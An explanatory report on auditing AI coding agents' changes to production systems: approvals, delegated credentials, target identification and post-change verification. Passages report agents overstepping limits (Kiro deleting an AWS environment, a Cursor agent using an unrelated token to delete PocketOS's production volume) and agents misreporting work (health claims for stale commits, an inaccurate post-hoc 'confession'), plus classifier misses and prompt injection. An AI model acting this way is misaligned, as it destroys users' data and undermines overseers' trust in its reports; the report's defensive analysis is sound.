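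Other studies suggest that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational and surveyed 2,590. Developers described fatigue and shallow or missing reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. However, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. That shift could help with a change like OPS-412, where the number is easy to read but it is hard to judge whether the database can cope with it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Both surveys rely on what developers say about their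 own work.

Records from open-source projects are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related repositories from 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author gave it a formal review. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use met this test. The rate for AI pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests it comes largely from a few people who submit many AI-written changes. In the sample used by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests written by people and AI together closed without any explicit review.

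A single approval gives an auditor only weak evidence that the reviewer paid attention. A reviewer who approved 900 changed lines eight seconds after opening them almost certainly did not read them, but taking an hour does not prove that they did. Comments help, though a reviewer can now have an AI write them. A company could learn more by testing the gate, as Anthropic did, by occasionally submitting proposals with a deliberate, harmless error and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would show how far to trust the company's approvals in general, though not whether the reviewer thought about OPS-412.

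### Senior engineers and automated approvers

One response to thin review is to require a more experienced reviewer. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* obtained an internal Amazon email and briefing about a series of outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on the *Financial Times* report, the briefing linked a trend of incidents to changes made with generative AI, and Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon's AI coding tools had also reportedly contributed to two AWS outages. Amazon disputed the press account, so the exact scope of the rule and AI's part in the outages remain uncertain.

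Such a rule has a sensible aim, since a senior engineer is more likely to know that a database cannot take 400 connections. But it gives more work to people who are already short of time, and it works only if authors say when they have used AI. To show that a company followed the rule, the record would need to include the author's and approver's seniority at the time of the change and whether AI was involved.

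The opposite response is to let software approve changes. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit Copilot's approvals to particular file paths. The payments company could therefore let Copilot approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to database settings. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone does not count as an approval. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval if someone pushes new commits afterwards.

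A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. With both features on, Copilot might supply the required approval for a change that another copy of Copilot wrote, and neither announcement rules this out. Such a review could still catch errors, but the reviewer may miss the same ones the writer did. A reader who sees "1 of 1 required approvals" would need to check which kind of account gave it. Under PCI DSS, a company that relied on Copilot's approval would probably have to persuade its assessor that Copilot is an authorised party.

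The information an automated approver sees also affects how far its decisions can be trusted. Anthropic designed its classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the classifier still let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the repository's existing history.

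### Approving each action or a batch

A company can require approval for each action or for several at once. For a batch, the approver agrees to a set of actions, *S*, and the executor checks that the action belongs to that set (*x* ∈ *S*) instead of testing *H*(*x*) = *h*. The grant contains a hash of the definition of *S*, so that nobody can widen the set later. *S* may be an exact list, such as a saved plan with 12 changes, or a range, such as "raise the connection limit on these three databases to no more than 400, once each, before 17:00".

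Approving each action separately lets the approver see exact values and the latest results. If the first database slows down after its limit goes up, the approver can refuse to change the second. The record is also easier to read, because each action has its own approval. This approach makes the most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, and for tasks where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

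The main argument for approving actions in a batch is that an approver who answers one request carefully may provide more protection than one who answers 50 by reflex. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people seem to engage more with plans. The comparison is not a fair test of safety, however, because a user might reject a plan for taking an approach they dislike. A batch can also reveal a problem that no single action shows. For example, three databases might each handle 400 connections, but the machine that hosts all three would run out of memory.

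For OPS-412 and most other planned changes to production, an exact list seems better than a range. The approver can consider the whole change once, and the executor can still compare every value with what the approver saw. A range is reasonable for routine changes that are easy to reverse, if each action's log entry contains the actual values and a reference to the grant. The range also has to be narrow enough to exclude some actions. If an engineer approves "whatever changes the ticket needs", almost any action will pass the executor's check, including a limit of 4,000.

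## Whose credential made the change?

An approval record shows who agreed to a new limit, but not who applied it. The cloud provider receives a credential and has no contact with the reviewer. In OPS-412, that credential belongs to `deploy-prod`, which several agents and people share.

A simpler set-up makes it easier to see how much a credential can prove. Suppose the agent changes the production database directly, with no pipeline in between. It could use the engineer's own login, an identity of its own, or a token that lets it act for the engineer. The database ends up the same each time, but the provider's log would contain a different line:

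```
14:13  engineer-27                     prod-db  limit 200 -> 400  success
14:13  config-agent                    prod-db  limit 200 -> 400  success
14:13  config-agent for engineer-27    prod-db  limit 200 -> 400  success
```

### Three ways for an agent to get access

The first line comes from a borrowed login, which needs no setup because an agent on the engineer's laptop can usually read the keys and tokens stored there. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists several that agents pick up this way, including repository keys and saved logins for cloud providers. An auditor can tell that someone or something used the engineer's login, but not whether it was the engineer, the agent, or a thief. Theft is a realistic possibility. In 2025, malicious versions of a software package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

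Borrowed and long-lived credentials seem to be common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Astrix, a security company, found that 88% of the servers needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the permission framework that AIMS builds on. Astrix analyzed published code, so its findings may not reflect what large companies run in production.

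In the second line, the agent has a workload identity. AIMS requires every agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that ties this identifier to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, the company's systems can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on. An auditor can then conclude that a program holding the agent's key made the change. The entry doesn't show who asked for the change. If ten engineers each give `config-agent` a task on the same morning, the log will show ten changes by `config-agent`.

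A workload identity can also let people do things they don't have permission to do. Suppose a support employee without database access asks the agent to raise the limit. The provider checks only the permissions of `config-agent`, so it accepts the change. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that a valid credential isn't enough to show that an action is authorized. The system also has to check whose authority the agent is using, and for what task.

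The third line needs a delegated token. The engineer logs in to the company's authorization server and approves the access the agent requested. The server sends the agent a code, and the agent returns it and proves its own identity with its key. The server then issues an access token, and neither the engineer nor the agent needs the other's secret.

An auditor can conclude from the third line that the server allowed `config-agent` to act for `engineer-27`, and that the provider accepted a change on that basis. The line isn't evidence that the engineer wanted a limit of 400, because the grant may be broad.

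### What the token contains

Many access tokens are short pieces of signed text. OAuth calls the fields in them claims. Decoded, the agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "auth.payments.example",
  "sub": "engineer-27",
  "client_id": "config-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "config-agent" },
  "aud": "cloud-database-api",
  "scope": "database-settings:write",
  "iat": 1791382320,
  "exp": 1791382920,
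  "jti": "tok-7f3a"
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the person who delegated access, here the engineer. The `client_id` claim identifies the program that obtained the token, here the agent. The `aud` (audience) claim identifies the token's intended recipient, and any other system should reject the token. Here the recipient is the provider's database service as a whole, so the claim doesn't show whether the agent changed production or staging.

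The remaining claims identify the server that issued the token (`iss`), the token itself (`jti`) and what it permits (`scope`). `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts ten minutes.

When an agent obtains a token on its own behalf, as in the second log line, `sub` usually identifies the agent, so an auditor shouldn't assume that it identifies a person.

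The `act` claim identifies the actor, the party that is using the subject's authority. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines it as part of a standard, RFC 8693, for exchanging one token for another. It becomes most useful when several programs handle a request. Suppose the agent calls the company's deployment tool, and the tool calls the provider. Kasselman and colleagues warn against letting the tool forward the agent's token, because this gives a thief more places to steal it. The tool should exchange the token for a new one instead. In the new token, `client_id` is `deploy-tool`, and one `act` claim sits inside another:

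```
"sub": "engineer-27",
"act": {
  "sub": "deploy-tool",
  "act": { "sub": "config-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, so an auditor reading the chain inwards can see that `deploy-tool` called the provider after receiving a request from `config-agent`, which was acting for `engineer-27`.

This chain is weaker evidence than it looks. RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only, so the provider doesn't use them to decide whether to allow a request. The standard doesn't define how to preserve the chain through several exchanges, or how a recipient could verify it. If the agent's first token identified the agent only in `client_id`, the new token might omit the agent. A program that exchanges its token twice can appear in the chain twice.

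RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the engineer. A company could therefore use token exchange everywhere and still produce the first log line.

Some proposals try to close these gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, which existing specifications lack. An individual submission to the IETF identifies a related problem in logs, which often capture isolated events and don't represent delegation consistently. This second problem is more immediate for an auditor, because the provider could receive a token that identifies both the agent and the engineer, check both identities correctly, and log only one of them.

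### Tying the token to the agent

The log lines would also be misleading if something other than `config-agent` presented its token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token. If a token expires at 14:22, a thief who finds it that evening can't use it. An auditor can also rule out that token for a change made at 16:00, provided the system checks expiry correctly. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials for this reason, and call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Such a key is hard to replace, carries no identity, and typically works for a long time. When a log shows that one was used, the possible users include everyone who has had a copy since the company created it.

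Proof of possession makes a stolen copy much less useful even before it expires. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe one widely applicable method. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key, *k*, in the token. With every request, *r*, the agent sends its public key, *K*, and a short signed proof, *p*. The provider accepts the token only if

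verify(*K*, *p*) ∧ *H*(*K*) = *k* ∧ request(*p*) = *r* ∧ fresh(*p*)

The first two conditions show that the sender holds the private key for this token. The third ties the proof to this request, and the fourth requires the proof to be recent, which makes it hard for a thief to reuse an old one.

In DPoP, request(*p*) covers the request's address and type but not its content, so the proof can't show whether the agent asked for 400 or 4,000. Kasselman and colleagues also list a method based on HTTP message signatures, in which the agent signs a hash of the content as well. If the provider stores the content and the signature, its log holds evidence that someone with the agent's key requested exactly 400.

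A signature on the request also lets the provider identify an agent behind a proxy. Company networks often route traffic through a proxy, which ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the provider. If the provider identifies callers only by their connection, it may log the proxy instead of the agent.

None of these methods shows why the agent made the request. AIMS forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, so that malicious instructions in a web page or ticket can't trick it into revealing them. But those instructions could still lead the model to request a harmful change, and the harness would sign that request with a valid signature.

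### What to log about a credential

A log should never contain the token itself. Many people and programs can read logs, and any of them could use a bearer token that hasn't expired. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump and uses it for a new transaction with different values. They recommend that systems log the token's identifier or a hash of it. An auditor can use either one to match the provider's entry to the authorization server's, as long as both systems log the same one.

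The server and the provider each hold part of the story, so a full record of a credential needs entries from both.

| Event | Who writes the entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Authorization server | Token identifier, agent, delegated subject, intended recipient, hash of the agent's public key, and the approval behind the token |
| Scope and lifetime | Authorization server | Permitted actions and systems, start time, expiry time |
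| Each use | Provider | Token identifier, time, exact target, effect-setting arguments, success or failure |
| Refusal | Whichever system refused | The same details as for a use or a request, plus the reason |
| Revocation | Both | Time and cause, and when the provider stopped accepting the token |

The seven minimum fields in AIMS cover much of this table, including decisions and revocations. They leave out the token's identifier, scope and lifetime, so a company that wants to trace a single token has to add them.

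Refused attempts to use a credential can matter as much as successful ones. Suppose the provider refuses a change by `config-agent` at 14:05, and the same change succeeds at 14:07 under `engineer-27`. The engineer may have stepped in to help, or the agent may have found the engineer's saved login and used it. A log of only successful changes would show an ordinary change by an engineer, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

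The record needs both the time the server revoked a token and the time the provider accepted the change, because revocation doesn't always take effect at once. Some providers ask the authorization server whether a token is still active. Others check the signature and expiry time themselves, and could keep accepting a revoked token until it expires or someone notifies them. AIMS requires systems that receive such a notice to enforce it without undue delay. If the server revokes a token at 14:15 and the provider accepts a change made with it at 14:17, an auditor can see the gap only if both times are recorded.

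Companies can buy some of this. Ganesan describes a Microsoft product that registers agents in a company's directory with a human sponsor, a DigiCert product that issues them certificates with a human owner, and a Cisco Duo gateway that authorizes each tool call and links its audit logs to identities. A gateway logs only the calls that pass through it, so its log won't show what an agent did when it used a borrowed login to connect directly to the provider.

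A buyer can run a test to find out what a platform logs. An engineer makes a harmless change by hand, then has an agent make the same change. Someone who wasn't involved then tries to tell from the platform's log which change the agent made. The test should also include a request that the platform will refuse.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's own proposal, dated November 2026, would have the program that signs an agent's calls also record them. He calls this program the Agent Authenticator. It runs separately from the agent, which can request actions but never holds a key. The Authenticator stores the keys in secure hardware where possible.

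The idea comes from passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key for each website. A passkey works only on the right website because the browser, rather than the person, supplies the site's identity. In Ganesan's design, the harness supplies the service's identity, which it takes from the live connection. A hidden instruction that sends the agent to an attacker's server achieves little because the agent has no key for that server.

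For OPS-412, it might work like this:

1. The engineer signs a mandate with a passkey. It lets `config-agent` change settings on the company's databases until Friday, and requires fresh approval for anything in production.
2. The agent asks to raise the production limit to 400. The Authenticator checks the request against the mandate and finds that it needs approval.
3. The Authenticator sends a summary of this one action to the engineer's phone. The engineer approves it with the passkey, which signs a hash of the request, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action.
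4. The Authenticator signs the request and writes a record of it. If the engineer had declined, it would have refused to sign and recorded that instead.
5. The provider checks the signatures, the mandate and the approval before it gives the agent access.

Each record lists the agent, whose mandate it acted under, the action, the target, and whether the Authenticator allowed or refused the action. The Authenticator signs these records with a separate key and links them in a hash chain. Each signed request includes the latest hash in the chain, so every service holds a checkpoint.

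This would solve much of the attribution problem. Someone reading the log could no longer mistake the agent for the engineer, and the log would include refusals. AIMS also gives agents verifiable identities, but it doesn't tie an agent's key to a particular device or to a person's passkey.

The record still has two of the gaps found in AIMS's minimum fields. It can't show whether the limit changed, because the Authenticator writes its entry before the provider acts. Ganesan's description of the record also doesn't list the action's arguments, so a company would have to make sure the record includes the value 400.

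The Authenticator covers only actions that need a credential. The harness reports local actions, such as editing a file, and the record labels them as harness-reported. A machine administrator can stop the Authenticator, though a regular signed signal is meant to make the interruption visible. On a laptop, it may also be hard to distinguish the agent's requests from those of another program running under the same user. Ganesan suggests human approval for high-risk actions as a further defence, but accepts that people may tire of approving them.

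Nobody has yet shown that the design works in practice. Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements. He argues that the design would have blocked or contained five real incidents, but this is his own judgement from reading about them. The design also depends on services agreeing to check the new signatures. If a service doesn't, the Authenticator can fetch an ordinary token and keep it away from the model, but this gives weaker assurance.

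### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS had a 13-hour outage in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

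Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts, although users can configure which actions it may take. That default doesn't establish whether Kiro requested authorization before this deletion, or whether anyone answered.

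The two sides also disagree about how many outages there were. Employees told the *Financial Times* about a second one, involving another Amazon tool called Q Developer. Amazon first said that the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The first reply is consistent with an incident in an internal system. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

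Amazon's account of the December outage and the one from the newspaper's sources can both be true if Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions and those permissions were too broad. Amazon explains why the credential allowed the change, while the sources describe what the agent chose to do with it.

Separate credentials would have made it easier to check the sources' claim. If Kiro used the engineer's role, a log entry that recorded only the role couldn't show whether the engineer or Kiro issued the delete command. Kiro's own log might show this, but Amazon hasn't published it. If Kiro had used a workload identity or a delegated token, and the log had kept the agent's name, AWS's own systems would have recorded which of them issued the command.

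Whether separate credentials would have prevented the outage depends on the permissions that came with them. If AWS had given Kiro its own identity but the same broad role, the deletion would have gone through just as before. A delegated token could have been safer if AWS had limited it to actions that both the engineer and the agent were allowed to perform. If *P* stands for a set of permissions, the token would then allow

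*P*(engineer) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(scope)

where ∩ means "only what all of these include". With deletion missing from the agent's permissions, the engineer's broad role would no longer have mattered. Someone would still have had to set the agent's permissions correctly, and Amazon's account is that somebody had already got a role wrong.

A separate credential also doesn't provide the missing second approval. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access, but The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The wording also leaves unclear what the peer reviews, and approving an engineer's access to production for an afternoon isn't the same as approving the deletion of an environment.

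Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is true of the permissions, since a script or a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But it doesn't explain why Kiro reportedly chose deletion as the best way to make the change, and giving Kiro its own credential wouldn't have altered that choice. With narrower permissions, AWS would have refused the attempt and logged the refusal.

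## Which system did the change reach?

A properly approved change made with a valid credential can still reach the wrong system. In OPS-412, if `deploy-prod` had access to both of the similarly named databases and the pipeline raised the limit on staging, the provider's log would still show a successful change by the expected account. A reader would notice the mistake only if the log entry identified the database precisely.

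### Names, defaults and identifiers

A ticket may call the database `payments-db`, but companies often give the production and staging copies the same name so that one configuration file works in both environments. People also reuse names. If someone deletes `payments-db` and creates a new database with that name, earlier log entries will seem to describe the new one.

A command can also leave out the target and rely on a default. The command-line tool of Railway, a company that hosts programs and databases, uses the project and environment saved by an earlier `railway link` command unless the user specifies others. An engineer might link the tool to production for a check and forget to switch back. The agent's next command would then run against production, and a log that kept only the command's text wouldn't show which environment it ran against. As a safeguard, the tool requires anyone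 who specifies a project to specify an environment too.

Even an exact identifier can cover more than one environment. On Railway, a volume is the disk space that holds a database's files. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines a volume instance as a volume in a specific environment, so one volume identifier may cover instances in both staging and production. *Railway GraphQL Collection*, a copy of Railway's request descriptions published by the developer jason-tan-swe, warns that an update without an environment changes every instance of the volume. The description of an agent tool can also mislead. Glama's *volume_delete*, a listing for a community-built Railway tool, describes the action as deleting a volume "from a service", which could sound like disconnecting the disk rather than deleting it.

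### Six fields that identify a target

A record needs several fields together to establish the target's identity.

| Field | Example for OPS-412 | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The address of the cloud provider's API | The executor, from the connection it opened |
| Account | `payments-live` | The provider, from the credential it accepted |
| Environment | Production | The provider, or the company's inventory if the provider has no such field |
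| Region | Frankfurt | The provider |
| Resource identifier | `db-7c19e2` | The provider, which assigns it once and never reuses it |
| State before the change | Limit 200, settings version 58 | The provider or the database, just before the change |

The agent writes none of these fields. It identifies the target from tickets, file names and earlier tool results, any of which may be wrong or out of date. The provider must determine which resource a request affects to carry it out, so the target it reports is better evidence of what will change. The agent's version is still worth keeping in a separate field, because a mismatch would help an investigator find where the misunderstanding began.

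The provider's answer can also be wrong about the environment, because the environment is often a label that someone at the company typed. If an engineer labels the production database "staging", the provider will return "staging". Keeping production in its own account reduces this risk, since the account field then also indicates the environment.

The last field helps when the other five are correct but the choice of resource is wrong. On 13 April 2026, a Railway customer, antjanlaban, described such a case in *Postgress volume lost*. A database had two volumes mounted at the same path and wouldn't start, so the customer used the API to delete one of them, which held the production data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. Each volume had its own identifier, but that didn't show which one held the live data. A record of each volume's size and latest write, taken before the deletion, might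 have.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The fullest accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the company's founder, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab for Railway, which hosted PocketOS.

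The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of his services. Abdelwahab says the token had access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, which Crane says erased the production data and the volume's backups within nine seconds.

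Sources give different dates for the deletion. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday and may be the date of the post instead.

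The length of the outage is also less certain than the widely repeated figure of 30 hours suggests. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion and that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, so his customers could work again, but without their recent bookings. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental companies to pick up cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

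Railway later recovered the data. Neither company gives the hour in its account, but Leib reported on 30 April that both had confirmed the recovery. Crane had good reason to think the backups were lost, because Railway warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

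The agent's request contained the address of Railway's API, the token and a volume identifier. It didn't include a project, environment or region, and the API didn't require them. Railway already had most of these details. Jason-tan-swe's copy of the request descriptions, which predates the incident, lists an environment, region, service and size for each volume instance.

Neither Crane nor Railway settles how a task in staging led to the deletion of production data. The agent may have picked the identifier of a separate production volume by mistake, or one identifier may have covered instances in both environments, so that the request deleted them all. A list of the instances under the identifier in the request, recorded just before the deletion, would have shown which explanation was right.

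### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether environments shared the identifier, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The model's explanation is weak evidence of what happened, because the model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question about an obvious disaster. A language model can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, whether or not it matches what led to the request. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* similarly advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

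Parts of the agent's confession are also inaccurate. The agent admitted to breaking a rule, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, such as a force-push, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway's API isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover what the agent did. The agent also called deleting a database volume irreversible, but Railway later recovered the data.

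The harness log would be more useful on these points. If the agent listed the volumes before deleting one, the log might contain Railway's response, including the environment. If the response listed the environment as production, that would cast doubt on the agent's claim that it thought it was deleting a staging volume. If the log contained no such query, that would support the agent's admission that it hadn't checked. Railway's own entry for the deletion would be the best evidence of the target.

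### Which controls would have stopped the request?

The simplest control is a credential that works in only one environment. Railway already offered project tokens that could be limited this way, so Crane's claim that every Railway token was "effectively root" (able to do anything) was too strong. According to Railway's *Public API*, a program can also look up which project and environment such a token belongs to, so an executor could check this before acting and log the result.

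A project token might not have prevented this deletion. If Crane's domains belonged to live services, the token for managing them would have needed access to production, where the database was. So Crane's other complaint, that he couldn't limit a token to certain operations, seems more important. Some providers do separate permissions by operation. Akamai's *Delete a volume* lists a specific permission for changing volumes, so a token with permission only for domains couldn't delete a volume in any environment.

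A bound approval is a stronger control if the executor compares the approved target with the provider's answer. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone approved the PocketOS deletion, so an executor that required such an approval would have refused to run it. But asking someone to approve the raw command might not have helped, because the approver would have seen only an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, with no sign that it belonged to production. The gate needs to get the six fields from the provider and show them to the approver.

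Railway's command-line tool has a related weakness. In a version from June 2026, after the incident, the prompt to confirm a volume's deletion gives the volume's name but not its environment. The tool looks for the volume in the environment the user selected, then sends the API only the volume's identifier, so even if the user selected staging, nothing in the request would limit the deletion to staging. The tool's requests to attach or detach a volume do include the environment.

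The comparison also has to happen where the agent can't bypass it. The agent called the API directly, so a check in Railway's dashboard or command-line tool would have made no difference. Either the provider has to make the comparison, or a separate executor has to hold the only credential that can delete a volume.

A provider can also refuse some dangerous requests without checking whether anyone approved them. Daytona, another hosting company, rejects requests to delete a volume that is in use. If the live database was still using the volume, this would probably have stopped the PocketOS request, whatever the agent believed about the volume. Northflank's *Delete volume* uses both a project identifier and a volume identifier, which would catch a volume from the wrong project but wouldn't distinguish staging from production within the same project.

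### Delayed deletion

Railway's main response was to make deletion reversible. Its dashboard already waited 48 hours before destroying a deleted volume, while the API destroyed it immediately. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too, and promises to make each token's level of access clearer. By August, Railway was advising customers to choose the narrowest token that met their needs.

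A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Abdelwahab wrote before the incident, describes how the dashboard emails administrators about a scheduled deletion. The dashboard also records who started the deletion and which set of changes it belonged to. However, the article's example code deletes the volume immediately if either of those details is missing. It would be safer to refuse the request, or at least delay it.

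The record should also distinguish "queued for deletion" from "deleted". In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, saw the API report success while the volume was still listed, and kept repeating a deletion that was already in the queue. Restoring a volume may not be simple, so a company that relies on the delay before deletion should practise restoring one before it has to. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer reattached a volume that was awaiting deletion but couldn't read its files.

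### When one change reaches several systems

Delaying deletions wouldn't help with OPS-412, where the danger is a wrong setting. Some providers let several databases share one group of settings. If `payments-db` belonged to such a group, raising the connection limit there would raise it for every database in the group, including any that can't handle 400 connections. An approval that listed only `payments-db` would correctly name one affected database but omit the others.

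The gate should therefore ask the provider for every resource that the change will affect, and include the whole list in the approval. Let *A* be the set of resources in the approval, and *R*(*x*) the set that the provider reports for action *x* just before execution. The executor goes ahead only if

*R*(*x*) ⊆ *A*

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In the PocketOS case, an approval for a staging volume wouldn't have included the production volume, so the check would have failed. The provider's list has to include indirect effects, such as the loss of backups, or the check could pass when it shouldn't.

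After the change, the record should have a separate entry for each affected database, with the database's identifier and previous limit. "Updated 12 databases" doesn't show which 12 changed or what limits an engineer would need to restore. Another database could join the group between the executor's check and the change. To avoid changing a database it hasn't checked, the executor can send the list's version number with its request, and the provider can refuse the request if the list has changed since the check.

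## What shows that the change had the approved effect?

Even if the provider's log shows that `deploy-prod` changed the limit on the right production database, with the result "success", the database could still be rejecting its 201st connection. "Success" in a log can refer to any of five claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

### Five claims behind "success"

| Claim | Evidence for OPS-412 | Writer | What can still go wrong |
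|---|---|---|---|
| Sent: the pipeline sent the request | The request, with its time and values | Pipeline | The connection drops, or the provider refuses the request |
| Accepted: the provider agreed to make the change | The provider's response and log entry | Provider | The database needs a restart before it uses the new limit |
| Applied: the new limit took effect | The database's startup entry, showing 400 | Database | Someone sets the limit back to 200 before anyone checks |
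| Read back: an observer queried the database and got 400 | The query, the answer, the time and the database's identifier | A monitoring program with its own login | The machine runs out of memory as more connections open |
| Healthy: the service stayed within set limits for a set period | Measurements for the whole period | Monitoring system | A fault appears after the period ends |

All five pieces of evidence must concern the same version of the same system. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

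### Comparing the running system with the approval

For a change to a program, the most precise check uses an artifact digest, a hash that identifies the exact software or configuration deployed. Suppose the payments company approves a new version of its checkout program with digest *d*. After the deployment, an observer asks the hosting platform which digest each running copy started from. If *I* is the set of running copies, the check passes only if

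digest(*i*) = *d* for every *i* in *I*

The platform has to supply the list of copies. If the observer counts only the copies that answer, it will miss a stuck copy of the old version. Version labels such as "latest" are a poor substitute for digests because people can reassign them to different software.

The tests must also have been run on the version with digest *d*. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. In one run, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

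To confirm that OPS-412 took effect, the observer has to read the connection limit back from the running database. A digest of the database program would be the same before and after the change, and a digest of the configuration file would confirm only the file. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, `SHOW max_connections` returns the limit in force, and the `pg_settings` view shows which settings are waiting for a restart. The observer should open its own connection with a read-only login and log the database's identifier with the result, so that a reader can tell the value of 400 didn't come from staging.

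Even a correct value may not achieve the purpose of the change. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page's requests still specified 100. The payments company's programs may also have their own caps that together limit them to 200 connections, so the record for OPS-412 should also show whether programs still wait for a connection on a busy day.

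To find side effects, the observer saves all the database's settings before and after the change and compares them. Let *P* be the set of planned differences and *O* the set of observed ones. The change matches its approval only if

*P* = *O*

Anything in *P* but not in *O* is work the pipeline left undone. This approval didn't cover differences that appear only in *O*. The provider may have caused them, for example by automatically adjusting a memory setting, or they may come from someone else's change at the same time, so an investigator should check the provider's log before attributing them to OPS-412.

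### Health thresholds and the observation window

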